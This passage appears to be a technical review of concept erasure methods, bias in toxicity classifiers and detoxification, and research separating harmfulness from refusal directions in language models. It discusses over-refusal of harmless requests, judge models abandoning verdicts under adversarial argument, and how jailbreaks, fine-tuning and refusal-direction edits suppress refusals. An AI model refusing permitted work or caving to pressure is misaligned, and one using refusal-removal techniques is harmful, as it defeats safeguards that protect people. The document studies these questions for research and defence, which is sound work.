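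In the synthetic dataset, the task was to detect number words such as "fifteen", and the concept was sentence length. Accuracy eventually fell to 50%, the same as random guessing, at every κ, and fell faster at higher κ.

On MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, the task was to detect whether one sentence contradicts the other, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "nobody". Accuracy fell to chance at every κ above 0.5. On one Twitter dataset, the task was to detect tweets that mention another user, and the concept was the author's gender. On the other, the task was to classify sentiment, and the concept was the author's race. Accuracy on both Twitter datasets fell below 60% at every κ above 0.5.

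Users of INLP would normally stop before this collapse, often when main-task accuracy starts to drop, but by then the mixing may already have made the classifier worse. In the synthetic data with κ = 0.8, accuracy dropped at the seventh projection. At that point, changing a sentence's length moved the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before INLP, so trying to remove the concept had made a clean classifier depend on it.

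The result also undermines *amnesic probing*, which removes a concept with INLP and treats a drop in performance as evidence that the model was using the concept. These classifiers' performance dropped even though they were not using the concept.

Kumar and colleagues found similar problems with *adversarial removal*, which trains the classifier together with a probe and penalises representations from which the probe can predict the concept. The method reduced reliance on negation words in MultiNLI but did not eliminate it, and it made no significant difference on the Twitter datasets. The probe's accuracy was also a poor measure of whether the concept features had been removed. If κ = 0.8, the task features alone predict the concept label 80% of the time, so a probe could reach 80% accuracy with or without the concept features.

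They therefore propose a *spuriousness score* based on the classifier's behaviour. It uses the minority examples, on which the usual correlation fails, such as contradictions without a negation word:

ψ = |1 − (accuracy on minority examples) / (a clean classifier's accuracy on them)|

If a clean classifier gets 80% of these examples right and the edited one gets 60%, the score is 0.25. In the synthetic data, where the concept could be changed directly, the score had a correlation of 0.83 with the effect of changing it. Calculating the score requires task labels, concept labels and a clean classifier for comparison.

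### What LEACE guarantees

The erasure method *LEACE* avoids the tilted boundary because it does not train a probe. It relies on the fact that a representation does not help linear classifiers predict a concept exactly when every class has the same average representation. A linear classifier's average score for a class equals its score for the class's average representation. With a convex loss, such as the logistic loss that trains most probes, variation around that average can only raise the expected loss. So if the class averages are equal, no linear classifier can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess.

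LEACE rescales the representation so that it varies equally in all directions, projects out the directions that covary with the label, and reverses the rescaling. In the balanced example, this takes one pass and leaves the computer feature unchanged.

In practice, much of INLP's damage is avoidable, because other methods delete far fewer dimensions. To remove 18 parts of speech from representations in the language model BERT, LEACE deleted 17 dimensions. INLP deleted 360 in 20 rounds, and a linear classifier could still do better than guessing the most common part of speech. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports a similar result for gender in word vectors. One projection along a difference in means protected against linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and it changed fewer words' nearest neighbours.

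However, like the difference in means, LEACE picks up any other feature that correlates with the label. Suppose hacking requests now outnumber threats four to one, and questions about doses outnumber programming questions four to one. The average harmful request is (5, 1.8) and the average harmless one is (−5, −1.8). The difference between them tilts 20 degrees towards the computer feature, so deleting it also deletes part of that feature.

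That leaves one number per request. On a suitable scale, it is −4 for threats (harmful), −1 for questions about doses (harmless), 1 for hacking requests (harmful) and 4 for programming questions (harmless). Harmful and harmless requests both average 0, as the guarantee requires, so a fully trained linear probe would give every request the same score. But a non-linear classifier could separate harmful from harmless requests perfectly, because each group has its own value. Even a fixed rule that labels requests above zero as harmful would be right 80% of the time, because the guarantee covers only convex losses, and accuracy is not a convex loss.

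### Leakage within subgroups

In this example, anyone who knows a request's topic can also recover whether it is harmful. Among requests about computers, the harmful ones are at 1 and the harmless ones at 4. Among the others, the harmful ones are at −4 and the harmless ones at −1. Ravfogel and colleagues warned in 2020 that gender could be hidden across a whole dataset but still detectable among nurses, and they proposed training each INLP probe on a single profession.

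He, Li and colleagues (2026) call this *conditional leakage* in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* and prove that it is sometimes unavoidable. In the example, 80% of harmful requests and 20% of harmless ones are about computers. Among both harmful and harmless requests, those about computers are 5 units above the others. Topic alone would therefore make the harmful average 0.6 × 5 = 3 units higher. The overall averages are equal only because harmful requests are 3 units lower than harmless ones on the same topic. Whenever the concept and the task label are associated and a linear classifier can still predict the task label, averages that are equal overall must differ within at least one task group.

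Their medical experiment tested classifiers that detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. The sensitive attribute was a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. About 88% of images with a tube showed pneumothorax, compared with 11% of the rest. He and colleagues scored classifiers on how well they ranked images, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. After LEACE, a linear probe for the tube scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the eraser. But much of the information about the tube remained. On new images, an attacker who knew the diagnosis and could use a neural network scored 0.771, compared with 0.870 before erasure. LEACE also damaged the useful information, lowering the linear score for detecting pneumothorax from 0.907 to 0.731.

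Their variant, TC-LEACE, instead removes differences between images with and without a tube separately within each diagnosis, and keeps the overall association between tube and diagnosis. The linear score for pneumothorax rose to 0.865, while the attacker's score stayed about the same, at 0.767. The benefit depends on a strong association. Across 85 pairs of facial attributes, most of them weakly associated, the improvement in task performance was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

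### Non-linear traces under a damage budget

The erasers in that experiment were linear. Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, tried to remove non-linear traces as well. Their method trains a small neural network to detect the concept and moves each representation against the gradient of that network's prediction. To help keep the activations within their normal range, it restricts each step to directions in which nearby natural representations vary, and to a fraction of the distance to those neighbours. The strongest version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and removes the largest differences in covariance between the classes.

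The comparison used 13 language models and three concepts, including the safety of an answer. Each method had a damage budget, which limited how far accuracy on a control concept could fall. The control for safety was helpfulness. Avitan and colleagues measured leakage as how much more accurate a newly trained neural network was than always guessing the most common label.

With a budget of 3 percentage points, LEACE left an average leakage of 18.6 points, INLP left 13.8, and MANCE++ left 0.0. MANCE++ stayed within the budget in 37 of 39 settings. Steps of similar size that weren't restricted to natural directions left 9.8 points and stayed within the budget in only 30 settings, so the restriction seems to help.

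These results are probably somewhat optimistic because Avitan and colleagues chose the best step of each iterative method on the same test data they reported, and because the budget covers only the control concepts they measured. In a parallel test on 40 facial attributes, MANCE++ stayed within budget for at least 39 when the controls were weakly correlated with the target, but for as few as 19 when they were strongly correlated.

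### Which damage is avoidable

Some of the overlap between concepts comes from how a network happens to store them. Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, measured this overlap by erasing one concept with LEACE and recording how much harder another became to predict. They then trained a transformation that separates the unwanted concept from the task before erasure. Accuracy on the worst-performing subgroup rose by an average of 21.89 points at comparable leakage. Using the transformation inside a language model would be harder, because the later layers learned to process the original activations.

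If the information worth keeping in a representation is statistically dependent on the concept, some of it also reveals the concept, so no method can keep all of it while erasing the concept completely. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) trains an encoder whose output should be independent of the concept, and a decoder that reconstructs the original representation from that output and the concept label. If both work perfectly, the output contains everything except the concept. The proof assumes that the rest of the information is independent of the concept.

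Current methods may still be well short of that limit. Simai and colleagues kept profession accuracy at about 74% on BERT representations of biographies, while gender prediction was near chance at about 56%. Their method didn't use profession labels. The best earlier method did, and kept accuracy at about 61%. In a simulation, small amounts of dependence caused only small losses.

The tilted probe, the mixing and the collapse under repeated projection are therefore flaws of method, and a single projection based on class averages avoids them. Linear erasure also leaves non-linear traces, which better methods can reduce. The loss caused by dependence between harm and topic is unavoidable only if that dependence also holds where the model will be used. If hacking requests outnumber threats four to one only because of how someone collected the prompts, rebalancing the data corrects the direction.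 If harmful requests really are about computers more often than harmless ones, the topic is evidence of harm, and erasing all evidence of harm also removes some information about the topic.

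## Toxicity scores as a stand-in for harm

Toxicity research shows where a confounded direction can come from, because researchers have studied each step between a reader's judgement and an edited model. People label texts as toxic or not, and a classifier learns to predict their labels. Researchers then use the classifier's score to filter training data, to steer generation by following the score's gradient, or to sort the examples from which they estimate a toxic direction. An error at one step carries over to later steps.

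Much of this research uses Perspective, a tool from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores a text from 0 to 1. The score estimates the probability that a reader would call the text toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone leave a discussion. Toxicity in this sense differs from harm, so a polite argument for denying a minority the vote may score lower than friendly swearing.

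### Labels that depend on the reader

Annotators often judge harmless text in African American English to be offensive. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined two collections of tweets labelled by crowdworkers. They used each tweet's vocabulary to estimate the probability that it was in this dialect, which is common among Black Americans but not limited to them. That probability correlated with the label "offensive" at 0.42 in one collection of about 25,000 tweets, and with the label "abusive" at 0.35 in the other, which had about 100,000.

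Those correlations alone don't show that the labels are wrong, so the researchers also ran an experiment with 1,351 tweets. Without context, annotators answered "yes" 42.5% of the time when asked if a tweet in African American English could offend anyone. This fell to 33.1% when the instructions included the tweet's dialect, and to 30.1% when annotators were asked to consider the author's likely race. The tweets were the same each time, so at least part of the problem comes from how annotators read them.

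Annotators' beliefs also affect the labels. For *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 people to rate 15 posts. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as less racist (correlation −0.57). Their scores had a correlation of only 0.09 with rating posts in African American English as racist, and Black and white annotators found those posts about equally offensive. Racist beliefs therefore seem to be a much better explanation for labels that miss racism than for labels that penalise the dialect.

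Even if every label is correct, the choice of texts can create a confound. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, studied 127,820 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. Since about a tenth of all comments were toxic, more than half of the comments containing "gay" were toxic. Classifiers trained on this data gave high toxicity scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man".

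To correct this, Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that used the over-represented words harmlessly. They then tested how well the classifier ranked toxic sentences above harmless ones when both mentioned an identity. The score rose from 0.952 to 0.960, where 1 is perfect, and performance on ordinary comments hardly changed. Adding the same number of randomly chosen passages lowered the score to 0.946, so the improvement came from balancing the words.

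How much such a confound distorts a direction depends on the estimation method. In the Wikipedia data, "gay" was about 13 times as common in toxic comments as in the others, so a classifier may put a large weight on it. A difference in means depends instead on the absolute difference in the word's frequency between the two groups, which is less than 3 percentage points. If the word adds a fixed vector to the activations, the difference in means would contain only about 0.03 times that vector. A dialect affects far more texts than one word does, so it could distort a difference in means much more.

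### Errors that classifiers add

A classifier can be more biased than the labels it learned from. Sap and Card's group trained one on the smaller collection and tested it on new tweets. Among tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive, it flagged 46.3% of those in African American English and 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. The classifier made these errors in addition to any already in the labels. Perspective had similar problems, rating "I saw his ass yesterday" 95% likely to be toxic and "I saw him yesterday" only 6%.

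The pattern appeared in other datasets too. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained simple word-based classifiers on five collections of tweets and applied them to tweets by people who wrote mostly in African American English or mostly in white-aligned English. In nine of 11 comparisons, the classifiers assigned a negative label, such as "hate" or "sexism", significantly more often to the first group's tweets. One classifier labelled 17.3% of that group's tweets offensive, compared with 6.5% of the other's. The researchers did not know which tweets were abusive, so some of the gap could reflect a real difference in abuse. The gap usually shrank but did not disappear when they compared only tweets containing the same slur or insult.

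Recent tests still find the problem, even though the training data and models have changed since these older studies. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) tested toxic-bert, a widely used open classifier, and found that on average it scored text in African American English as 1.8 times as toxic as text in standard American English. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services. The services often relied on words for groups, such as "black", to predict hate speech. They flagged too many reclaimed slurs and too many replies that argued against hate, and all five missed too much hate expressed in coded language.

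Similar biases affect *reward models*, which score a chatbot's answers during training. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) lists cases in which a reward model reversed its ranking of two answers after translation into African American Language, another name for the dialect. One of the translated answers was a refusal to promote discriminatory ideas. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports an average accuracy loss of 4% on such text, much smaller than the gaps in the older toxicity classifiers. But a reward model influences everything a chatbot learns in that stage of training, so even a small bias could matter.

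### Harm in polite words

Classifiers that rely on offensive words also miss harmful text that doesn't contain them. *Annotators with Attitudes* includes the post "I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference", which has no slur or swearword. It belonged to a group of anti-Black posts that annotators rated, on average, above 3.5 out of 5 for offensiveness.

Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, measured both kinds of error in five open systems and 11 languages. Their harmful texts expressed hatred without slurs, profanity or explicit insults. Their harmless texts resembled hate speech on the surface, for example because they quoted an insult to condemn it. The systems were a list of offensive words, a toxicity classifier and three *guard models*, which are language models trained to judge whether a request to a chatbot is harmful. These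 are the results for English:

| System | Harmless texts flagged | Hateful texts missed | Ranking of hateful above harmless texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 52.7% | 60.7% | 0.43 |
| Toxicity classifier | 51.8% | 42.1% | 0.52 |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 41.3% | 15.0% | 0.73 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 26.2% | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| PolyGuard, 7 billion parameters | 60.7% | 0.7% | 0.87 |

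In the last column, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The toxicity classifier scored close to chance on these texts, so changing its threshold would mostly reduce one type of error while increasing the other. PolyGuard missed almost no hateful texts, but it also flagged most of the harmless ones. Native speakers scored 0.99 on a comparable measure.

The larger guard models are clearly better than the older classifier, at least in English. In Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters, none of the three models ranked texts much better than chance. The test may understate what guard models can do, because they were designed for a different task. Two of the three researchers work for a company that builds moderation systems. Their test does not include the company's products, but the company could benefit from evidence that existing systems fail.

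Even a better classifier would miss some harm. Sabadin and colleagues give the example of the message "don't tell your mum about our chats". An adult stranger might send it to a 13-year-old to isolate the child, or an older sibling might send it while planning a surprise present. A classifier that receives only the message must give both the same score. Training it on more correctly labelled single messages would not help, because the missing information is in the conversation and the relationship.

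### Optimising against the score

The simplest use of a toxicity score is to filter training data by removing every document that scores above a threshold. This also removes any harmless text that the classifier wrongly flags. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and tested the filters they described. The filters reduced harmful content, but they also worsened the underrepresentation of groups that are vulnerable to discrimination.

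Methods that follow a classifier's gradient, such as *Plug and Play*, can move a model away from harmless text written in a dialect. If the classifier gives text a higher toxicity score because of the dialect, avoiding the dialect lowers the score. A fixed toxic direction has the same problem if the toxic examples used to estimate it contain more of the dialect than the non-toxic ones. Choosing SAE features with those examples can also cause this problem.

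*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) tested four detoxification methods on GPT-2 medium, a small language model. The first continued the model's training on non-toxic text, and the second was *Plug and Play*. The third, GeDi, combined the model's probabilities with those of a smaller model. The fourth generated ten texts and kept the one with the lowest toxicity score. All four used the same collection of labelled online comments.

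The researchers measured *perplexity*, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text. *Plug and Play* multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on non-toxic tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on non-toxic tweets that mentioned minorities. They also compared tweets in white-aligned English with versions of the same tweets in African American English. Perplexity was about three times as high on the African American English versions before detoxification, and almost 400 times as high with GeDi at high strength.

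That last ratio is hard to interpret because GeDi's default strength makes perplexity almost infinite, but human ratings are easier to understand. Crowdworkers compared the detoxified models' continuations with the original model's on 50 prompts in each dialect. All the detoxified models stayed on topic less well when the prompt was in African American English. Workers preferred GeDi's continuation as the more on-topic one only half as often for these prompts as for those in white-aligned English. Xu and colleagues attribute some of the general loss of quality to training the methods on online comments and testing them on tweets.

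Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, found the same pattern in a larger model with 1.4 billion parameters. They trained versions of it on web text after removing every document with a Perspective score above a threshold. The strictest threshold, 0.05, kept 22% of the documents. The resulting model predicted ordinary text about as well as a model a third of its size trained on unfiltered text.

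Filtering harmed the model's predictions more for some groups than for others. Before filtering, the model predicted text about male and female actors almost equally well, but afterwards it was worse on text about the female ones. Of the ethnic groups tested, it had been best on text about Hispanic Americans, and filtering worsened those predictions most. It already predicted tweets in African American English less well than tweets in white-aligned English, and filtering widened the gap.

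These measurements can miss severe damage if the researchers apply the filter to the model's output instead. Suppose a filter accepts only 1% of texts about female actors and all other texts. Each text about a female actor then keeps at least 1% of its original probability. The standard measure of prediction error, called *loss*, is the negative logarithm of a text's probability divided by its number of tokens. For a text of n tokens and an acceptance rate ε, it can therefore rise by at most:

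−ln(ε)/n

For 100 tokens and ε = 0.01, that is 0.046. By comparison, Welbl and colleagues' strictest training filter raised loss by 0.17 even on the documents least likely to be toxic. A filter could therefore remove almost everything a model writes about women while hardly changing its loss on such text.

### Grading with the same classifier

Researchers often measure success with the classifier that guided the intervention, or with one trained on similar data. This can hide harm that remains and the removal of harmless text. Suppose a model writes 100 texts, of which ten contain open insults, five contain veiled insults, ten mention gay people harmlessly, and 75 are harmless and mention no group. The classifier flags 20 texts, the ten with open insults and the ten that mention gay people, and misses the five with veiled insults.

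An intervention that removes everything the classifier flags reduces measured toxicity by 100%. But a third of the harmful texts remain, because the classifier doesn't flag veiled insults. The intervention also removes ten harmless mentions that the classifier had flagged, and their removal counts as a reduction in toxicity.

Human ratings can correct the score. Welbl and colleagues had at least three people rate each of 300 texts per detoxification setting. After strong detoxification, raters judged most of the texts that Perspective still scored as likely toxic to be harmless. We would expect this if detoxification removes real toxicity more easily than the classifier's mistakes, because those mistakes would then make up more of the texts it flags. In the most strictly filtered model, 30.2% of the texts scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

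Perspective scores also differed from human ratings in the comparison between dialects. The strictly filtered model produced at least one text that Perspective scored as toxic for 22% of prompts in African American English and 14% of prompts in white-aligned English. Human raters found similar and very low toxicity for both. A developer who relied on Perspective might have filtered more strictly to fix a difference that human raters did not find.

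People who rate only a model's output can't see what it has stopped writing. Raters found almost no difference in grammar, clarity or consistency between the detoxified models and the original, even though filtering had made the model worse at predicting minority dialects and topics. To detect over-removal, researchers need a separate test on harmless text that the model might handle worse after the intervention, such as Xu and colleagues' prompts in African American English.

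*Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) presents TIDE, a method that lowers the Perspective toxicity score of a model's output by adjusting the prompt's embeddings. TIDE tries several small random changes, scores the resulting texts, and uses the scores to estimate which direction lowers toxicity. It repeats this until the score falls below 0.5. The share of difficult prompts for which GPT-2 Large produced at least one text scoring above 0.5 fell from 63.9% to 0.3%. That result partly follows from the design, because the method stops at the same Perspective score that is used to define success. Scoring the texts with a second classifier would be a check on the result, and cheaper than hiring human raters.

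Saglam and Kalogerias therefore rescored the texts with Detoxify, a classifier not used in the optimisation. They compared TIDE with RAD, a method that guides generation with a reward model, at a setting that gave similar fluency. On GPT-2 Large, TIDE's average maximum toxicity was 25% lower than RAD's according to Perspective, but only 6% lower according to Detoxify. On a Qwen model, TIDE still scored much lower than RAD under Detoxify (0.091 compared with 0.237). Most of the reduction in toxicity seems real by either measure, but using Perspective for both optimisation and evaluation made TIDE look better than it was in at least one comparison.

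Detoxify is only partly independent of Perspective, because two classifiers can make the same mistakes. Unitary, which developed Detoxify, also released toxic-bert, the classifier that gave higher scores to African American English in Ghimire's test. If TIDE made a model avoid the dialect, that might register as an improvement on both Perspective and Detoxify.

Language models can also act as judges and may be better at recognising veiled insults, but their verdicts are not always stable. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tested nine frontier models on 14 judging tasks, using examples on which judges were likely to be uncertain. Repeating a question, adding random characters or changing the order of arguments altered between 2% and 9% of verdicts, depending on the model. When another model argued against the judges over several turns, they changed 69% of their yes-or-no verdicts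 on toxicity. On the tasks with known answers, changing verdicts under this pressure usually made them less accurate. A judge that scores each text once, without debate, would face only the smaller instability, but even stable verdicts could include a dialect penalty.

### When an imperfect score still helps

Choosing texts with lower toxicity scores reduces average harm if texts with higher scores are more harmful on average, even when the scores are biased and many are wrong. Welbl and colleagues found that, across their detoxification methods, average human toxicity ratings mostly fell as average Perspective scores fell. For prompts in African American English, strict filtering reduced the average human toxicity rating from 0.11 to 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Crowdworkers also found less toxicity with all four detoxification methods that Xu and colleagues tested.

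Interventions can reduce toxicity that the classifier misses. *Optimus* (Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues, 2026) adapts a chatbot using conversations that may contain toxic replies. It replaces each reply the classifier flags with a harmless one, trains the chatbot on the result, and then trains it further to prefer the replacements to the originals. This method still reduced toxicity when the classifier was up to 85% worse at finding one type of toxic reply. The chatbot apparently generalised from the replies the classifier caught to some of those it missed.

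That result is reassuring about residual harm but much less so about over-removal. If the classifier flags harmless replies in a dialect, *Optimus* replaces those too and trains the chatbot to avoid them, and the chatbot could generalise from those mistakes just as it does from correct flags. A lower average also doesn't show which speakers are worse off. Xu and colleagues warn that speakers of African American English might have to switch dialects for a detoxified model to work well for them.

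Using an imperfect toxicity score is easiest to justify when a model produces a lot of open abuse and the intervention is mild. Once most of the abuse is gone, pushing the score lower may remove little harm while continuing to damage harmless text. Welbl and colleagues think that less biased classifiers could reduce this trade-off. The two sizes of Qwen3Guard offer some support for this. In English, the larger one produced fewer false positives and fewer false negatives, which changing the threshold alone could not achieve.

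## The refusal direction and the model's judgment of harm

Experiments since 2025 suggest that language models can represent a request's harmfulness separately from the decision to refuse it, and that adding the refusal direction therefore often fails to make a model judge requests more strictly. A researcher might mistake the refusal direction for the model's representation of harm because a safety-trained chatbot refuses most harmful requests and answers most harmless ones, which makes refusal a natural proxy for harmfulness.

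### Two differences in one contrast

Researchers still estimate refusal directions with Arditi and colleagues' method, which mixes harmfulness with refusal. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026), for example, subtracts the average activation on 450 harmless prompts from the average on 450 harmful ones.

Suppose that harmfulness adds a vector u to the activation and refusal adds a vector v. Compared with an answered harmless request, the average activations are then:

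| | Refused | Answered |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | u + v | u |
| Harmless request | v | 0 |

The usual method compares refused harmful requests with answered harmless ones, which gives u + v. If u and v are perpendicular and equally long, this direction lies 45 degrees from each, and ablating it leaves half the squared length of each.

Harm can be separated from refusal by using the model's mistakes, which are the harmful requests it answers and the harmless ones it refuses. The difference between answered harmful requests and answered harmless ones is u, and the difference between refused and answered harmless requests is v. But a well-trained model makes few mistakes. One labelled set in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, built from XSTest, has 161 refused harmful requests and 194 answered harmless ones, but only 32 of each kind of mistake.

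The additive model is also too simple because it implies that refusal adds the same v whether or not the request is harmful. In Gemma 2 9B, the same researchers estimated one refusal direction from harmful requests alone and another from harmless requests alone, and the cosine between them was only 0.28. Sampling noise explains only part of this, since estimates from separate halves of the data had cosines of 0.86 for harmful requests and 0.77 for harmless ones. Refusing a harmful request may be a different internal process from refusing a harmless one. The refused and answered requests may also differ in other ways. If a model answers some harmful requests because the harm is subtle, the direction estimated from harmful requests will also reflect subtlety.

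### Harm and refusal at different tokens

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used all four groups to find where a model represents each property. They recorded activations in Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3 at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes a few template tokens after the instruction. The model has processed the full instruction by both points, so it could represent harmfulness or refusal at either.

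At each token, the researchers computed one cluster from harmful requests the model refused and another from harmless requests it answered. They then checked which cluster the model's mistakes were closer to. A harmful request that the model answered matches the first cluster in being harmful and the second in being answered, so its position indicates whether harmfulness or the model's response matters more at that token.

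At the last instruction token, harmful requests that the model answered clustered with other harmful requests, and harmless requests that it refused clustered with other harmless ones. At the last prompt token, both kinds of mistake clustered instead with requests that had received the same response. Among the neighbouring tokens that Zhao and colleagues tested, the last instruction token was the only one where both kinds of mistake clustered by harmfulness in all three models.

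*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* raises the counterargument that the model might still represent harmfulness at the last prompt token, but incorrectly. If the model misclassified the question about killing a Python process as a threat, it would place the question among the harmful requests and refuse it for that reason. The clusters would look the same, so clustering alone cannot rule this out.

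If Gemma's activations near the end of the prompt reflected only the model's response, the difference between refused and answered harmless requests would point along the usual refusal direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* found a cosine of only about 0.10 between the two in a large pool of requests. The cosine was 0.53 with 23 refused harmless requests from XSTest, whose safe prompts deliberately resemble unsafe ones. Over-refusals triggered by a harmful-sounding word may therefore share much of the usual refusal direction, while other over-refusals mostly do not.

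Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the last instruction token by subtracting the centre of the harmless cluster from the centre of the harmful one. They took the refusal direction from the last prompt token. In Llama 2, the cosine between the two directions was only about 0.1. By the angle formula, ablating a direction that far from harmfulness would leave 99% of the squared harmful signal. However, a model can write the same information along different directions at different tokens, as in Wattenberg and Viégas's example of toxicity. The low cosine is therefore weaker evidence of two separate concepts than it first appears.

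### Asking the model whether a request is harmful

Adding either direction makes the models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone cannot show that the directions do different things. Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a *reply inversion task*, in which the prompt describes what the user wants and asks if it could cause harm. The model must answer "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. This reverses the usual link between harm and refusal, because a harmful request now calls for an affirmative word and a harmless one for a word that resembles a refusal.

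If a direction increases the harmfulness that the model perceives, adding it should change "No" to "Certainly". If it only makes the model produce words of refusal, adding it should favour "No". The examples that Zhao and colleagues give fit this reasoning:

| What the user wants | Without steering | Steering with the harmfulness direction | Adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| To make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
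| To make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

In the full results for harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction also tended to reverse the answer, while adding the refusal direction mostly left it at "No". The bomb example is more informative about the refusal direction. If that direction had made the request seem more harmful, the answer would have stayed "Certainly". Instead, adding it made the model deny that helping to make a bomb could cause harm, although the same direction makes it refuse ordinary requests.

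*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* labels its graph for this task "refusal rate", but answering "No" to a question is not the same as declining to answer it. A reader on the forum LessWrong argued that if the refusal direction mostly produced "No" answers, it had failed to cause an actual refusal. This might undermine the claim that the direction controls refusal at all.

The reply confirmed that the graph shows the share of "No" answers and explained that the researchers count refusals by searching for typical refusal words. It added that the term "refusal direction" describes what the direction does. The direction's effect may be shallower than a true decision to decline, and it is an open question whether models represent such a decision at all. The reader then asked what would happen without the instruction to answer "Certainly" or "No". Zhao expected that the model would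 sometimes ignore the question and decline to answer, and sometimes say something like "No".

The objection does not affect the result for the harmfulness direction, since a push towards refusal words cannot explain a change to "Certainly". But it weakens the argument that the refusal direction leaves the model's judgment of harm unchanged. For a harmless request, "No" is both the correct answer and the word that the refusal direction favours. If adding the direction made the model judge a cake recipe to be somewhat dangerous, the push towards "No" could hide that change. For the refusal direction, the experiment therefore shows only a strong effect on the choice of words. Answer words unrelated to refusal, such as "A" and "B", would make a better test.

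A later replication also had mixed results. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) steered two newer models along a harm direction. This reversed 33% of the answers in Qwen2.5-14B. In Llama-3.1-8B it reversed 23% at first, but none in a stricter test that compared the harm direction with random directions of the same size. In that test, steering along the harm direction pushed answers towards "safe" instead. Reblitz-Richardson therefore bases the causal claim on the Qwen model alone.

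### Recognising harm without refusing it

If a model represents harm and refusal separately, it can recognise that a request is harmful and still answer it. Zhao and colleagues found signs of this with jailbreak prompts, which people write to get harmful requests past a model's safety training. These prompts lowered the refusal signal overall, but for some kinds of jailbreak the harmfulness signal at the last instruction token stayed strong. They also report that fine-tuning models to accept harmful instructions had little effect on the models' internal classification of those instructions as harmful.

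These cases show why the refusal direction is a poor proxy for the model's recognition of harm. An intervention can remove most refusals and leave that recognition largely unchanged. This is residual harm in the sense used so far, because the harmful concept survives the intervention. The surviving signal is useful here because a developer can still read it from the activations when the model's behaviour no longer reflects it.

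*Latent Guard*, a detector that Zhao and colleagues built, classifies a request as harmful or harmless by comparing its activation with the two clusters, so it needs no separate guard model. It was about as accurate as Meta's guard model Llama Guard 3 8B across different kinds of jailbreak, and sometimes more accurate.

The largest advantage that Zhao and colleagues highlight for Latent Guard was on harmful requests that use persuasive arguments. They report that Latent Guard, using activations from Qwen2, detected 75% of these requests, while Llama Guard 3 detected 17.8%. Every request in that test was harmful, so a detector that flagged everything would score 100%. Latent Guard apparently did not get its score by flagging too much, because it also did well at recognising harmless requests that the model had wrongly refused.

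This is good evidence that the activations contain information about harm that the model's refusals do not reflect, but weaker evidence that the clusters represent harmfulness itself. Latent Guard depends on example requests, so it could also learn topics or words that harmful requests tend to share. However, it correctly classifies over-refused requests as harmless even though they often contain alarming words, which is evidence that it does not simply detect such words.

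A model can also have a strong internal signal of harm and still not refuse. *HARC* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method that ties the harmfulness and refusal directions together, so that the model is more likely to refuse when it detects harm.

### What the refusal decision depends on

Separating harmfulness from refusal doesn't show whether a model's refusals depend on a general representation of right and wrong or on something narrower. Reblitz-Richardson investigated this mainly in OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developer, Ai2, also released training checkpoints.

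To represent moral content, Reblitz-Richardson collected activations on pairs of morally loaded and neutral sentences, such as one about returning extra change given by mistake and one about counting it. The differences yielded up to 16 directions, which together form a *moral subspace*. A separate judgment direction came from comparing activations just before the model approved of something with those just before it disapproved.

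Reblitz-Richardson then used 42 pairs of similarly worded requests with opposite moral status. For example, one request might ask for help embezzling from an employer, and the other for help managing the employer's money honestly. Copying activations from one request into the model's processing of the other changed how far the model's state lay along the refusal direction. Reblitz-Richardson next copied only the part of the activations in the moral subspace and measured how much of this change it reproduced. If refusal depended on moral content in general, a larger moral subspace should reproduce more of the change.

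| Moral directions copied | Share of the change in judgment | Share of the change in refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

For moral judgment, the share of the change that the moral subspace reproduced kept growing as the subspace widened, but for refusal it stopped at around a quarter. About 76% of what moved the refusal signal therefore lay outside the moral subspace. A single harm direction, computed from the difference between harmful and harmless requests, reproduced 0.33 of the change, at least as much as all 16 moral directions together. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo depends on a narrow harm signal and makes little use of the model's other representations of morality.

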